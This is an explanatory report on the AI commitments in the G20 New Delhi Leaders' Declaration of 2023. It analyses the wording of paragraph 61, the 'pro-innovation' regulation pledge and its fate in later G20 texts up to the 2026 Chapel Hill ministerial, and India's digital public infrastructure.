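# The G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration of 2023 and its commitments on artificial intelligence

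## What the declaration says about AI and how it was agreed

The leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, adopted the New Delhi Leaders' Declaration at their summit in India on 9 September 2023. Its 83 numbered paragraphs cover subjects including growth, debt, food, climate, gender equality and the war in Ukraine. Paragraph 61, headed "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All", takes up about 160 of the declaration's roughly 14,000 words. In it, the leaders reaffirmed a set of AI principles from 2019 and pledged to follow a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. They also said they would promote AI for development and hold more talks on how the world should govern the technology.

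### The G20 and the force of its declarations

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and heads of state and government have met as the G20 since 2008. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since the New Delhi summit, the African Union. It has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat to carry work from one year to the next. Each year, the member holding the presidency chairs the meetings, sets the agenda and drafts the declaration. India held the presidency in 2023 and Brazil in 2024. The Institute for Competitiveness (2024), an Indian research body, notes that critics often raise the lack of a secretariat, the G20's limited membership and the non-binding nature of its agreements.

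Much of a declaration takes shape before the leaders arrive. Ministers for finance, health, the digital economy and other fields meet during the year and issue their own documents. Each member also has a representative called a sherpa, often a career bureaucrat according to Outlook Business, who negotiates the leaders' text with the other sherpas. John Kirton belongs to the G20 Research Group, a network of scholars and students that the University of Toronto coordinates. In *The G20 New Delhi Summit's Significant Performance*, Kirton (2023) counted 701 commitments in the ministerial documents of India's year, many of which reappeared in the declaration.

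The G20 works by consensus. The leaders restated this in paragraph 81 of the declaration, adding that all members take part on an equal footing. In practice, any member can hold up wording it opposes.

Members' obligations under a G20 declaration are political. No court or G20 organ can compel a government to act on a declaration, and a government that ignores one risks little beyond its credibility. The closest thing to supervision comes from an outside body, the Research Group in Toronto. It identifies the commitments in each declaration, selects a few and rates every member's compliance with them. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the group's rules. Under these rules, a passage counts as a commitment if it is discrete, precise, politically binding and directed at the future, and if the members promise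 to act themselves. General statements of aspiration do not count.

Whether a statement counts as a commitment therefore depends largely on its verb. Under the manual, "will" and "pledge" commit a government, "welcome" and "urge" do not, and "promote" and "support" depend on the context. In a 2020 study that the manual summarises, Kirton and Jessica Rapson classified the verbs in more than 200 G20 commitments as strong or weak. Of the ten factors they tested, verb strength best predicted whether members complied. This does not prove that strong verbs cause compliance, since governments may reserve them for things they already intend to do.

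### Paragraph 61, clause by clause

The AI paragraph is on page 24 of the G20's official PDF. The leaders begin by stating that the rapid progress of AI "promises prosperity" and a larger digital economy, but they include no matching sentence about a danger. They then state their aim of using AI for the public good in a "responsible, inclusive and human-centric manner" while protecting people's rights and safety.

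The declaration then lists eleven matters that "must be addressed" for the responsible development, deployment and use of AI: the protection of human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, biases, privacy and data protection. The list is odd because it mixes a defect in AI systems (biases), roughly the absence of that defect (fairness) and one tool for reducing it (regulation). The leaders did not rank the eleven, explain any of them or specify who must address them. It could be the job of governments, the companies that build AI, or the G20 itself.

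In the fourth sentence, the leaders say they "will work together to promote international cooperation and further discussions" on international governance for AI, in order to unlock its potential, share its benefits equitably and mitigate its risks. "Further" could be an adjective, meaning more discussions, or a verb, meaning to advance them. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), the Research Group's assessment of the summit, treats it as a verb. On either reading, the leaders promised discussions but did not promise that these would result in rules or say where they would be held.

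In sub-point (i) of three, the leaders reaffirm the G20 AI Principles of 2019 and "endeavour to share information" on ways of using AI in the digital economy. The sub-point does not mention sharing information about accidents, test results or experience with regulation.

In sub-point (ii), on regulation, members say they "will pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises AI's benefits and takes its risks into account. The leaders did not define "pro-innovation". Because the wording is "regulatory/governance", a government with a binding AI law and one with voluntary guidance can both claim to fit the phrase. The risks mentioned are those "associated with the use of AI", although the earlier list of concerns also covered development and deployment.

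Sub-point (iii) reads in full, "Will promote responsible AI for achieving SDGs." UN members adopted the SDGs, or Sustainable Development Goals, in 2015 with a 2030 deadline. The leaders attached no target or money to this promise.

Brittaney Warren, also of the Research Group, reviewed the whole declaration the day after its release. *The 2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Commitments* (Warren 2023) lists 242 commitments, six of them in paragraph 61. Warren classified five of those six under the digital economy, which has only twelve commitments in total, and the sixth, on the SDGs, under development. To show how binding the commitments are, the table sets Warren's count beside the operative words. The last column applies the Toronto manual's rules where they cover the verb and ordinary usage otherwise.

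| Subject | Operative words | In Warren's count? | How far the words commit members |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for the public good | "It is our endeavour to" | Yes | To an attempt |
| The eleven concerns | "must be addressed" | No | Passive, with no actor |
| Cooperation and talks on governance | "we will work together to" | Yes | To action, of an unspecified kind |
| The 2019 principles | "Reaffirm our commitment to" | Yes | Weakly, because it repeats an old promise |
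| Sharing information | "endeavour to share" | Yes | To an attempt |
| Regulation | "Will pursue" | Yes | To action, on an undefined approach |
| The SDGs | "Will promote" | Yes | To action, with no target |

Warren is generous to include the two "endeavour" clauses. To endeavour is to try, so a government that tries and fails, or tries only a little, has kept its word. The Global Governance Program does not classify "endeavour", but it rates "strive", a near synonym, as strong because the dictionary definition includes trying hard and struggling. That may be a workable rule for coding hundreds of verbs. For someone who wants to know what a government has to do, though, "will pursue" commits it to act, while "endeavour to share" commits it only to try.

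Even where the verbs are firm, the commitments are vague. A government could probably present any AI policy short of an outright ban as pro-innovation and mindful of risk, so it is hard to say what would breach sub-point (ii). The AI paragraph was not unusual in this. Kirton judged most of the summit's commitments weak because leaders had largely promised to continue what they were already doing, explore options, support others' work or commission studies.

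Paragraph 61 does not mention generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, although ChatGPT had been open to the public for nine months when the leaders met. It also does not mention frontier models, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, or catastrophic risk. It uses the word "safety" twice without explaining it. The leaders set no deadline and created no body to take the work forward.

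The G20 leaders made more specific commitments in the same declaration on other subjects where they agreed. They created a working group on the empowerment of women and looked forward to its first meeting under Brazil's presidency. They asked a health and finance task force to report back in 2024. On crypto-assets, three paragraphs before the one on AI, they endorsed recommendations from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and scheduled a discussion among finance ministers for October 2023. Unlike the crypto paragraph, the AI paragraph has no institution in charge, no document to implement and no date.

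The declaration also briefly mentions AI in its parts on development and education. In paragraph 24 the leaders recognise AI's role in progress towards the SDGs, and in paragraph 30 they commit to helping schools and teachers keep pace with technological advances, including AI.

### The principles of 2019

In paragraph 61, the leaders named only one existing AI document, the G20 AI Principles of 2019. The principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD adopted them in May 2019 as part of a recommendation to governments, and G20 trade and digital economy ministers took them up on 9 June, under Japan's presidency. Later that month, in Osaka, the leaders committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI guided by the principles, which they described as non-binding. Several G20 members, including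 China, India and Russia, do not belong to the OECD but accepted its principles through the G20.

Raina and Batra list the five:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- Human-centred values and fairness.
- Transparency and explainability, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can understand its results.
- Robustness, security and safety.
- Accountability, which makes those who build and run AI systems answerable for their proper working.

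Four of the eleven concerns in paragraph 61 (transparency and explainability, fairness, safety and accountability) come almost directly from this list. The sub-point on regulation also has a precedent in the guidance for policy makers that ministers acknowledged alongside the principles in 2019, which aimed at "maximizing and sharing the benefits from AI, while minimizing the risks and concerns". The New Delhi declaration keeps the aim of maximising the benefits but commits members only to take the risks into account, which is weaker than minimising them. It is unclear whether anyone contested that change, and little can be concluded from it because the leaders also wrote "mitigate risks" one sentence earlier.

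G20 leaders had addressed the principles at earlier summits before reaffirming them in 2023. Raina and Batra recount that leaders at Riyadh in 2020 acknowledged a collection of national policies that put the principles into practice, and that leaders at Rome in 2021 said they would advance them with attention to small firms and start-ups.

In November 2023, two months after the New Delhi summit, the OECD updated its definition of an AI system to reflect recent developments such as generative AI, and in May 2024 it revised its AI principles. These changes did not alter what the G20 leaders had reaffirmed, because the declaration specified the year 2019.

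India accepted the AI principles with the other members at the Osaka summit. It declined to join the Osaka Track, a separate initiative on cross-border data flows that Japan launched there, and some accounts confuse the two. India's presidency was therefore consistent with the country's earlier position when it drafted a reaffirmation of the AI principles in 2023.

### From Bengaluru to New Delhi

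The G20's digital economy ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023, three weeks before the summit, but the declaration's paragraph on AI did not originate there. Their three subjects were digital public infrastructure (shared systems for such things as identity and payments), security in the digital economy, and digital skills. The main text of the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Summary* (2023) mentions AI once, in paragraph 28, where the ministers welcome Brazil's plan to work on it the following year, along with connectivity, the integrity of information and digital government. An annex on training adds that automation and AI may eliminate some jobs and change others.

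In mid-August the digital ministers left AI to the next presidency, but on 9 September the leaders adopted a paragraph on it under its own heading. The two documents do not show who proposed the paragraph or which members asked for which words. The official PDF file is still labelled "Zero Draft" but contains the adopted wording, so it offers no earlier version for comparison. The dates do show that the leaders' AI paragraph was not copied from a text their digital ministers had already settled. Much of its vocabulary was familiar from earlier G20 texts, which may have made late agreement easier.

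The hard bargaining was over the war in Ukraine. The G20 had agreed on two paragraphs about the war at Bali in November 2022, but The Wire (2023) reported that countries withdrew their agreement within a couple of months. India's ministerial meetings then had to work around the dispute. At Bengaluru, the ministers agreed on everything except paragraph 24, on the war, which India issued as a chair's summary. In separate footnotes, Russia rejected the paragraph's inclusion and China stated that the meeting was the wrong place to discuss geopolitics. India could not use a chair's summary for the disputed text at the summit if it wanted a declaration from all the leaders.

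Amitabh Kant, India's sherpa, said reaching agreement took over 200 hours of negotiation, 300 bilateral meetings and 15 drafts, according to Rediff's *200 hours, 300 meetings* (2023). The drafts he counted concerned the war in Ukraine. In a post quoted in USI of India's *Navigating Geopolitical Complexities*, he called agreement on those paragraphs the most complex part of the G20. The German ambassador to India recalled that the sherpas of India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia shared the final text as a hard copy.

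Negotiators won Russia's agreement by softening the passage on the war. Kirton notes that they dropped the words "Russia" and "aggression" from the Bali text and referred instead to the UN resolutions that contain them. The leaders reached consensus on the afternoon of the summit's first day, and India released the declaration at once, with half the meeting still to come. The presidents of Russia and China did not attend, but both countries accepted the whole text, including paragraph 61.

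## The promise of "pro-innovation" regulation

In paragraph 61, the G20 leaders made one 22-word promise about how they would regulate AI. Most of its meaning depends on the adjective "pro-innovation", which they did not define. The term had a fairly exact meaning in British policy at the time, and in 2026 G20 ministers used it again as the heading for much more detailed recommendations. Between 2023 and 2026, members adopted and repealed very different kinds of AI rules without breaking the promise.

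### Where the phrase came from

British ministers were using the term before the New Delhi summit. They put it in the title of a policy paper in July 2022, and again in March 2023 in the title of a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy. In this second document, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), they proposed that existing regulators should apply five principles in their own fields:

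- Safety, security and robustness.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability.
- Fairness.
- Accountability and governance.
- Contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy.

The principles would have no legal force at first, and ministers did not plan a new AI regulator. Regulators would look at what people use AI for, because a chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

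Ministers' "pro-innovation" approach still included regulation. They reported industry complaints that the lack of cross-sector AI rules caused uncertainty, and argued that people would be slow to adopt a technology they did not trust. They also expected to give regulators a legal duty later to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary version was working.

It is plausible that British negotiators brought the term "pro-innovation" to New Delhi, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The G20 leaders cited no British document. The term was also in wider use; the white paper itself applies it to a separate review of regulation by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser.

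The connection between New Delhi and the next summit is much easier to show, because the two declarations describe a "pro-innovation" approach in almost the same words. The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than eight weeks after the G20 met. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, including 16 of the G20's 21 members. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), participants recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks associated with AI". The G20 leaders had written "the use of AI" rather than "AI".

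The Bletchley Declaration also lists the same eleven concerns as paragraph 61, in the same order, changing only "biases" to "bias mitigation". It does not mention the G20, but it almost certainly draws on the New Delhi text or a common source, since two groups working separately would be unlikely to produce such a close match.

The participants also changed the sentence on regulation. They added "proportionate", a frequent word in the British white paper, and weakened the verb, recognising only that countries "should consider the importance of" such an approach. They said it could include classifying AI by risk, as the EU's law does. The sentence appeared in a document about AI's dangers, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments concerned mainly with safety could therefore accept the G20's wording on benefits and risks.

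### What four members did

A promise to regulate in a certain way should rule out some policies. The records of the EU, China, the United States and India are a fair test of whether the G20's promise did, because their governments took very different approaches.

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when the leaders met in New Delhi. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places legal duties on suppliers of high-risk systems, for example those that screen job applicants. The bans have applied since February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties, which were then due to apply from August 2026. Biometric Update's *India charts cautious path on AI regulation with Governance Guidelines* describes the EU's changes as an attempt to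 boost innovation. The Act already listed supporting innovation among its purposes, so the EU could claim that both the original law and its relaxation were "pro-innovation", as the G20 put it.

China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, 25 days before the summit. Companies that offer such services to the public must keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. In the same measures, the authorities promised to encourage innovation and give development and security equal weight. They have since added other rules, including a requirement to label AI-generated content from September 2025.

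US President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2024* (2025), an Indian survey of national policies published that April, described the United States as favouring a "pro-market" regulatory environment. By September 2026 American officials were pressing other G20 members to avoid new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

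India drafted the declaration, and its own policy perhaps comes closest to what most people would call "pro-innovation". In November 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI Governance Guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, instead of proposing a new AI statute. Biometric Update reports that the ministry received more than 2,500 submissions during its consultation.

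All four could say they had kept the promise. The American case shows the problem most clearly. Biden could point to the risks that his order took into account, and Trump could point to the innovation that revoking it would allow. If a government can keep the promise either by issuing an order or by revoking it, the promise doesn't help it decide whether to have the order.

There is also little sign that the declaration influenced these policies. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and China's measures were already in force when the leaders met. The G20 Research Group did not examine the question. For its compliance report, Raina and Batra scored the promise of international talks on AI but not the promise on regulation.

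### A change of emphasis or an empty phrase

Some commentators thought the sentence important. Soon after the summit, Rahul Matthan, a columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint, observed in *New Delhi Declaration* that the G20 had highlighted AI's benefits, while other international forums had concentrated on its risks and harms. He linked the promise on regulation to the leaders' wish to use AI for the public good, and called the approach optimistic. In *AI and the G20*, Stal likewise saw the New Delhi summit as a fresh start after three summits that had mostly repeated existing commitments on AI.

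There is a good argument for putting benefits first. Rules can delay useful products as well as harmful ones, and a delay that keeps people from getting a better medical test harms them too, though less visibly. A government that thinks only about AI's possible harms will tend to regulate too much. The British white paper similarly argued that legislating too early could burden businesses and leave a government less able to respond to later advances.

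The opposing view is that a promise compatible with every member's policy commits none of them. The four records above support this, and so does the white paper, which shows that the term can be given specific content. British ministers had used "pro-innovation" for a scheme with named principles, regulators to apply them and a condition for legislating. The G20 leaders adopted the adjective without any comparable detail. Governments with incompatible legal systems may have needed that vagueness to reach consensus, but it left no way to check whether they kept the promise.

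Matthan's reading describes the declaration's tone better than its obligations. The leaders dwelt more on benefits than the governments at Bletchley later did, and tone can matter in diplomacy because negotiators often start from wording that everyone has already accepted. But the Bletchley participants made the pro-innovation promise in nearly the same sentence while warning of catastrophe. Most of the optimism in the New Delhi text is in the sentences around the promise, such as the opening one about prosperity.

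### Rio and Johannesburg

G20 leaders addressed AI again in each of the next two years, and ministers did so in September 2026. The table compares their wording on benefits and risks. It also includes the Bletchley Declaration because that text contains a borrowed sentence.

| Text | How the approach is introduced | On benefits | On risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, September 2023 | "Will pursue" | "maximizes the benefits" | "takes into account the risks" |
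| Bletchley, November 2023 | "should consider the importance of" | "maximises the benefits" | "takes into account the risks" |
| Rio de Janeiro, November 2024 | "will seek to promote" | "enabling us to benefit" | "will limit risks" |
| Johannesburg, November 2025 | No sentence on a regulatory approach | "equitably share its benefits" | "mitigate risks" |
| Chapel Hill, September 2026 (ministers) | "should promote" and "aim to" | "maximize the benefits" | "protecting our peoples from risks" |

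The G20's *Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration* (2024) reuses much of the New Delhi text. Paragraph 77 opens with the same sentence about prosperity, repeats the eleven concerns and adds data governance as a twelfth. The leaders replaced "responsible" AI with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. They also mentioned generative AI, which they had left out in 2023, and said they would remain "mindful of its challenges".

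In the Rio text, the leaders weakened one part of their promise on regulation and strengthened another. They replaced "will pursue" with "will seek to promote", which is weaker because, like "endeavour", it commits them only to trying. They also replaced "takes into account the risks" with "will limit risks", which is stronger because a government can take a risk into account and still accept all of it, whereas limiting a risk means reducing or containing it. The leaders also dropped the aim of maximising benefits. On balance, the Rio text gives more weight to risk than the New Delhi text did.

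The Rio leaders were more specific about work than about regulation in general. In paragraph 78 they acknowledged that AI poses risks to workers' rights and well-being, and encouraged companies to consult their workers when introducing it. They also welcomed a decision by G20 labour ministers to set guidelines for using AI at work. Elsewhere, they called for more discussion of AI's effects on copyright holders.

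In Johannesburg a year later, the leaders dropped the promise of "pro-innovation" regulation from the declaration's AI section and did not replace it (G20, *South Africa Summit: Leaders' Declaration*, 2025, paragraphs 44 to 47). They recalled the New Delhi and Rio declarations, but only for their commitments to "harness the potential" of digital technologies. They kept the list of twelve concerns, which includes "regulation", and the paired aims of sharing benefits and mitigating risks. They also welcomed the work of a G20 task force on AI.

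The leaders gave no reason for dropping the phrase. The absence of the United States, which boycotted the Johannesburg summit, does not obviously explain the change, because the other members had accepted the phrase twice before. It may have been lost when the South African presidency turned the AI section towards development in Africa.

The G20 declaration of 2023 is separate from the "New Delhi Declaration" produced at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. India also hosted that summit, but it was the successor to the Bletchley summit, not a G20 meeting. MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, quotes the 2026 declaration as supporting policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

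### The Chapel Hill statement and the Carolina Principles

The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and revived the term "pro-innovation". Technology and trade ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official said before the meeting that the United States would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

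The ministers divided the G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) into six "pillars", and gave the first the title "Pro-Innovation Policy Frameworks". They warned there that "outdated or inflexible" regulation can restrict innovation unintentionally, and called for frameworks that are proportionate and adaptable. The other five cover a wide range of policy:

- **Public services.** Governments aim to pilot AI in areas such as health and education, measure the results and expand what works.
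- **Skills.** Ministers support retraining, apprenticeships and AI education, partly through voluntary partnerships with companies.
- **Intellectual property.** Each member will settle through its own legal process how copyright applies to AI.
- **Standards.** Technical standards should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and consumers will decide through market competition which AI models suit them best.
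- **Supply chains.** Members seek to remove unnecessary barriers to market access, including unnecessary requirements to store data within a country.

A companion document, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), gives more detailed guidance on regulation. Its 24 aims cover a technology's path from research through testing and sale to general use. One aim for testing is to use regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a regulator relaxes some rules so that a company can try out a product.

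Three of the aims for general use cover regulation in much more detail than the leaders did in 2023. Under these aims, governments should apply existing sector rules to new technologies where appropriate, so a medical regulator, for instance, would handle medical AI. They should write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. When they assess a rule, they should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", meaning the benefits people lose if a technology arrives late or never.

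Much of this resembles the British white paper of 2023, which also relied on sandboxes and on existing regulators and their knowledge of their own fields. No public record shows that the American drafters worked from it. But the British plan also gave regulators principles on safety, fairness and redress, and the government promised to monitor risks across the economy. The Carolina Principles have no equivalent list of protections, although ministers did ask for "appropriate risk management" during trials and said that regulators' understanding of risks should guide the use of sector rules.

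The third aim is the largest change in how the G20 weighs benefits against risks. The leaders in New Delhi mentioned the risks of using AI, and the ministers in Chapel Hill added the opportunity cost of not using it. A regulator considering an AI system for diagnosis would then have to think about both the patients a faulty system might harm and those who miss out while the regulator deliberates. That reasoning is sound, and the ministers listed opportunity cost "among other factors". But they included no matching aim on harm that would be hard to reverse, such as damage from a system that spreads widely before anyone finds its faults.

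The two Chapel Hill documents also omit much of the earlier cautionary language. The list of concerns from New Delhi, Rio and Johannesburg is gone, and neither document mentions bias, human oversight, explainability or ethics, though privacy and data protection remain. Ministers wrote of "secure and trustworthy" AI instead of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The word "safety" appears once in the statement, in a passage about comparing test data to ease trade. The ministers acknowledged the 2019 AI Principles, which leaders had previously reaffirmed, and endorsed "risk-based approaches" where appropriate, but the documents give risk less space than any of the three leaders' declarations.

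Some news reports made the agreement sound stricter than it is. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* presented it as a call to avoid regulation that would hinder innovation. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) described the principles as favouring rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical ones. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked for this approach at the meeting, but ministers did not write it into either document. They also did not rule out new regulators. Every item in the Carolina Principles follows the words "we aim to", and ministers called on members to develop their own policies and preserve their national sovereignty.

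This leaves the EU able to keep the AI Act, despite the Act's many cross-sector rules. EU officials could argue that the Act fills gaps in existing law, and critics could reply that it duplicates existing protections. The Carolina Principles are at least specific enough to support that debate, unlike the New Delhi sentence.

"We had all 20 countries agree," US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). But two of the G20's members are regional unions, and the statement was made on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said governments could apply the principles "within any legal system". He meant this as praise, but that flexibility is also why such different governments could sign.

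Their differences were still visible at the meeting. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, pointed to the vulnerabilities that rogue AI models had exposed, TechRepublic reported. China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for a fair global system of AI governance based on broad consensus, according to *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quoted Lutnick calling the result "a historic moment of unity". The Carolina Principles have only the ministers' backing so far, and the leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

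## AI for development and digital public infrastructure

Paragraph 61 ends with a promise to "promote responsible AI for achieving SDGs". The leaders did not explain how they would do this, although they had acknowledged in paragraph 23 that only 12 percent of the SDG targets were on track. They gave more detail about digital public infrastructure (DPI), another technology for development, in paragraphs 55 and 56, at the start of the same chapter. India had put DPI at the centre of its presidency's development agenda.

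### India's identity and payment systems

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of shared digital systems that both governments and companies can build services on. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, for identity, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), for payments.

Aadhaar gives each enrolled resident a 12-digit number linked to biometric data such as fingerprints. A bank opening an account can send a customer's number and fingerprint to the system, which confirms whether they match. By March 2026 India had generated more than 1.44 billion numbers, according to *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), an overview from the government's Press Information Bureau. IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) reported that Aadhaar handled about 100 million checks a day in September 2026 and that its operator was preparing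 for as many as 300 million.

UPI connects accounts at different banks, so a customer can pay a shopkeeper instantly by phone. It carried 10.58 billion payments in August 2023, just before the G20 summit, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies' *The G20 and India's Digital Public Infrastructure*. In November 2026 it carried 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees, or about 1,260 rupees each, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7 percent of India's payments by number but only 9.6 percent by value.

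India also has systems for sharing official records. DigiLocker, with 676 million users, lets people store authenticated documents on their phones and decide who may see them.

Much of the benefit comes from combining these systems. A welfare office can use Aadhaar to confirm a claimant's identity and pay the money straight into a bank account, and the claimant can then spend it through UPI, all without AI.

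### The framework and the leaders' verbs

At Bengaluru in August 2023, the digital ministers agreed on a voluntary framework for DPI, which they annexed to the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023). It has three components:

- Technology, meaning software, protocols and standards that work together and that people can reuse for different purposes. The code can be open source, proprietary or both.
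- Governance, which covers laws, policies and technical safeguards, along with oversight institutions, complaints procedures and long-term funding.
- Community, meaning the companies and civil society groups that take part and build on the systems.

Ministers added twelve suggested principles. Some are about engineering and say that systems should work with one another, consist of parts that developers can change separately, and cope with sudden demand. Others concern users and cover inclusion, privacy, human rights and the handling of grievances. The rest include intellectual property protection and adequate financing. Ministers explained that "public" can refer to public benefit and access, so a DPI system does not have to belong to the state. Designers can use the framework as a checklist, but it includes no test for identifying a badly run system.

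In paragraph 56, the G20 leaders "welcome" this framework and India's plan for a Global Digital Public Infrastructure Repository, an online library where countries can voluntarily share their systems and experience. But they only "take note of" India's proposal for a One Future Alliance, which was to give low- and middle-income countries training, technical help and "adequate funding support". In diplomatic language, taking note of a proposal means acknowledging it without approving it.

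India had presented the Alliance in June 2023, according to KNN India's *India to form One Future Alliance for willing nations* (2023). At Bengaluru, the digital ministers were no more enthusiastic than the leaders, noting "the discussion initiated by the Indian Presidency". The UN Development Programme, which advised India's presidency, described their reaction more generously, writing in *G20 Digital Ministers Recognize Digital Public Infrastructure as an Accelerator* that the ministers "expressed interest in" the Alliance.

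The leaders used stronger verbs for DPI elsewhere in the declaration. In paragraph 5 they "commit to" improving access to it, and in paragraph 21 they "endorse" voluntary recommendations on using it to bring more people into the financial system. They were evidently comfortable with DPI as a policy, and probably used the weakest verb for the Alliance because it would have needed money from other members.

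### From shared infrastructure to shared AI

The leaders did not connect AI with DPI, though the two subjects share a chapter and a development aim. Neither subject appears in the paragraphs on the other (55 and 56 for DPI, 61 for AI). The leaders came closer to linking them in paragraph 24, on the SDGs, where they recognised the role of "digital transformation, AI, data advances" and endorsed principles on using data for development. Ministers also included avoiding "erroneous algorithmic bias" in the DPI framework's principle on inclusion, without naming AI.

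Indian officials and others have since linked AI to digital public infrastructure. A national identity or payment system is expensive to build, but many organisations can then use it cheaply. Shared datasets, computing power and AI services could similarly help countries that cannot afford to develop AI from scratch. The Press Information Bureau calls digital technology a "public good" and links India's willingness to share it to "Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam", Sanskrit for "the world is one family". The phrase was the theme of India's G20 year and reappeared in the declaration of India's 2026 AI summit, in a passage on making AI resources affordable. India has applied the idea of shared AI resources at home through a government portal with 38,000 AI processors, and it plans to add more than 20,000.

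AI and digital public infrastructure are also connected in practice, because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, may have to prove whom they are acting for. The chairman of Aadhaar's operator expects people to delegate identity checks to such agents and is preparing the system for this, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents*.

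The argument is stronger for data and software than for computing power. Letting one more country copy a dataset or an open-source program costs almost nothing. But a processor training one laboratory's model is not available to anyone else, and somebody has to pay for its electricity. Countries can share processors only if they ration them and keep funding them, and the G20 leaders had avoided promising such funding for the Alliance.

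### Privacy, exclusion and state control

DPI's supporters acknowledge that it can threaten privacy. The G20 ministers warned at Bengaluru that poorly developed systems could lead to data breaches and "improper and unlimited access to personal data". They proposed building privacy protection into the design and funding systems properly. Aadhaar's operator, for instance, is working on selective data sharing, which could let a shop confirm a customer's age without seeing the rest of the record.

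The effect of digital public infrastructure on exclusion is harder to assess. If a fingerprint reader fails or a village has no signal, a person can lose a benefit they would have received by filling in a paper form. Supporters reply that people without digital identity or bank accounts are already excluded. The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) estimates that 2.9 billion people, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, lack a digital ID for online transactions. India's programme of basic bank accounts grew from 147 million accounts in 2015 to 577 million in March 2026.

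The Indian government also credits digital welfare payments with saving more than 4.31 trillion rupees between 2015 and March 2024, partly by removing duplicate and fake beneficiaries. But the government also saves money when the system wrongly rejects a genuine claimant, so the figure does not show that only ineligible people were removed. According to GDN's *Inclusivity Measurement Project*, countries often do not know who benefits from DPI and who remains excluded. The project is developing a way to measure this in 15 countries between 2026 and 2028. Exclusion also matters for AI, because a model trained on public records will poorly represent people who are missing from them.

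Critics of state control worry that a government running the identity system behind bank accounts, benefits and health records could track a person across all of them, or cut that person off from all of them at once. The usual reply is that the alternative is often a private platform that isn't accountable to voters, and that the G20 framework includes oversight and grievance procedures. But the framework is voluntary and defers to each country's "applicable legal frameworks", so it gives people little protection where the law already allows the state wide access to their data. *Taking Forward Digital Public Infrastructure for the Global South* (2025), from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, makes the related argument that strong institutions are as essential as rules on rights and trust.

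### What India and others built

India launched the global repository of digital public infrastructure (DPI) after the summit, together with a Social Impact Fund to promote DPI abroad, according to Digital Watch's *India launches global repository for digital public infrastructures post G20*. Early entries included Australia's and Singapore's digital identity systems and the EU's identity wallet. The Press Information Bureau reports that India has contributed more entries than anyone else, but gives no figures for how many governments have used the repository or built anything with its help.

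The One Future Alliance seems never to have got beyond a proposal. The bureau's overview has a long section on India's DPI diplomacy but does not mention the Alliance. India has instead worked largely through bilateral agreements, which it had signed with 24 countries by February 2026. Most of these are developing countries, such as Kenya, Ethiopia and Sri Lanka, and Brazil is the only G20 member. UPI is live in eight countries outside India, including France and the United Arab Emirates. More than 25 countries are adopting or exploring MOSIP, an open-source identity platform developed in India.

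Poorer countries can also get help from elsewhere. The World Bank supports DPI in more than 80 countries. In the 50-in-5 campaign, countries help one another build safe and inclusive systems. The campaign gained 11 new members in the year covered by the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *2025 DPG Ecosystem Report*.

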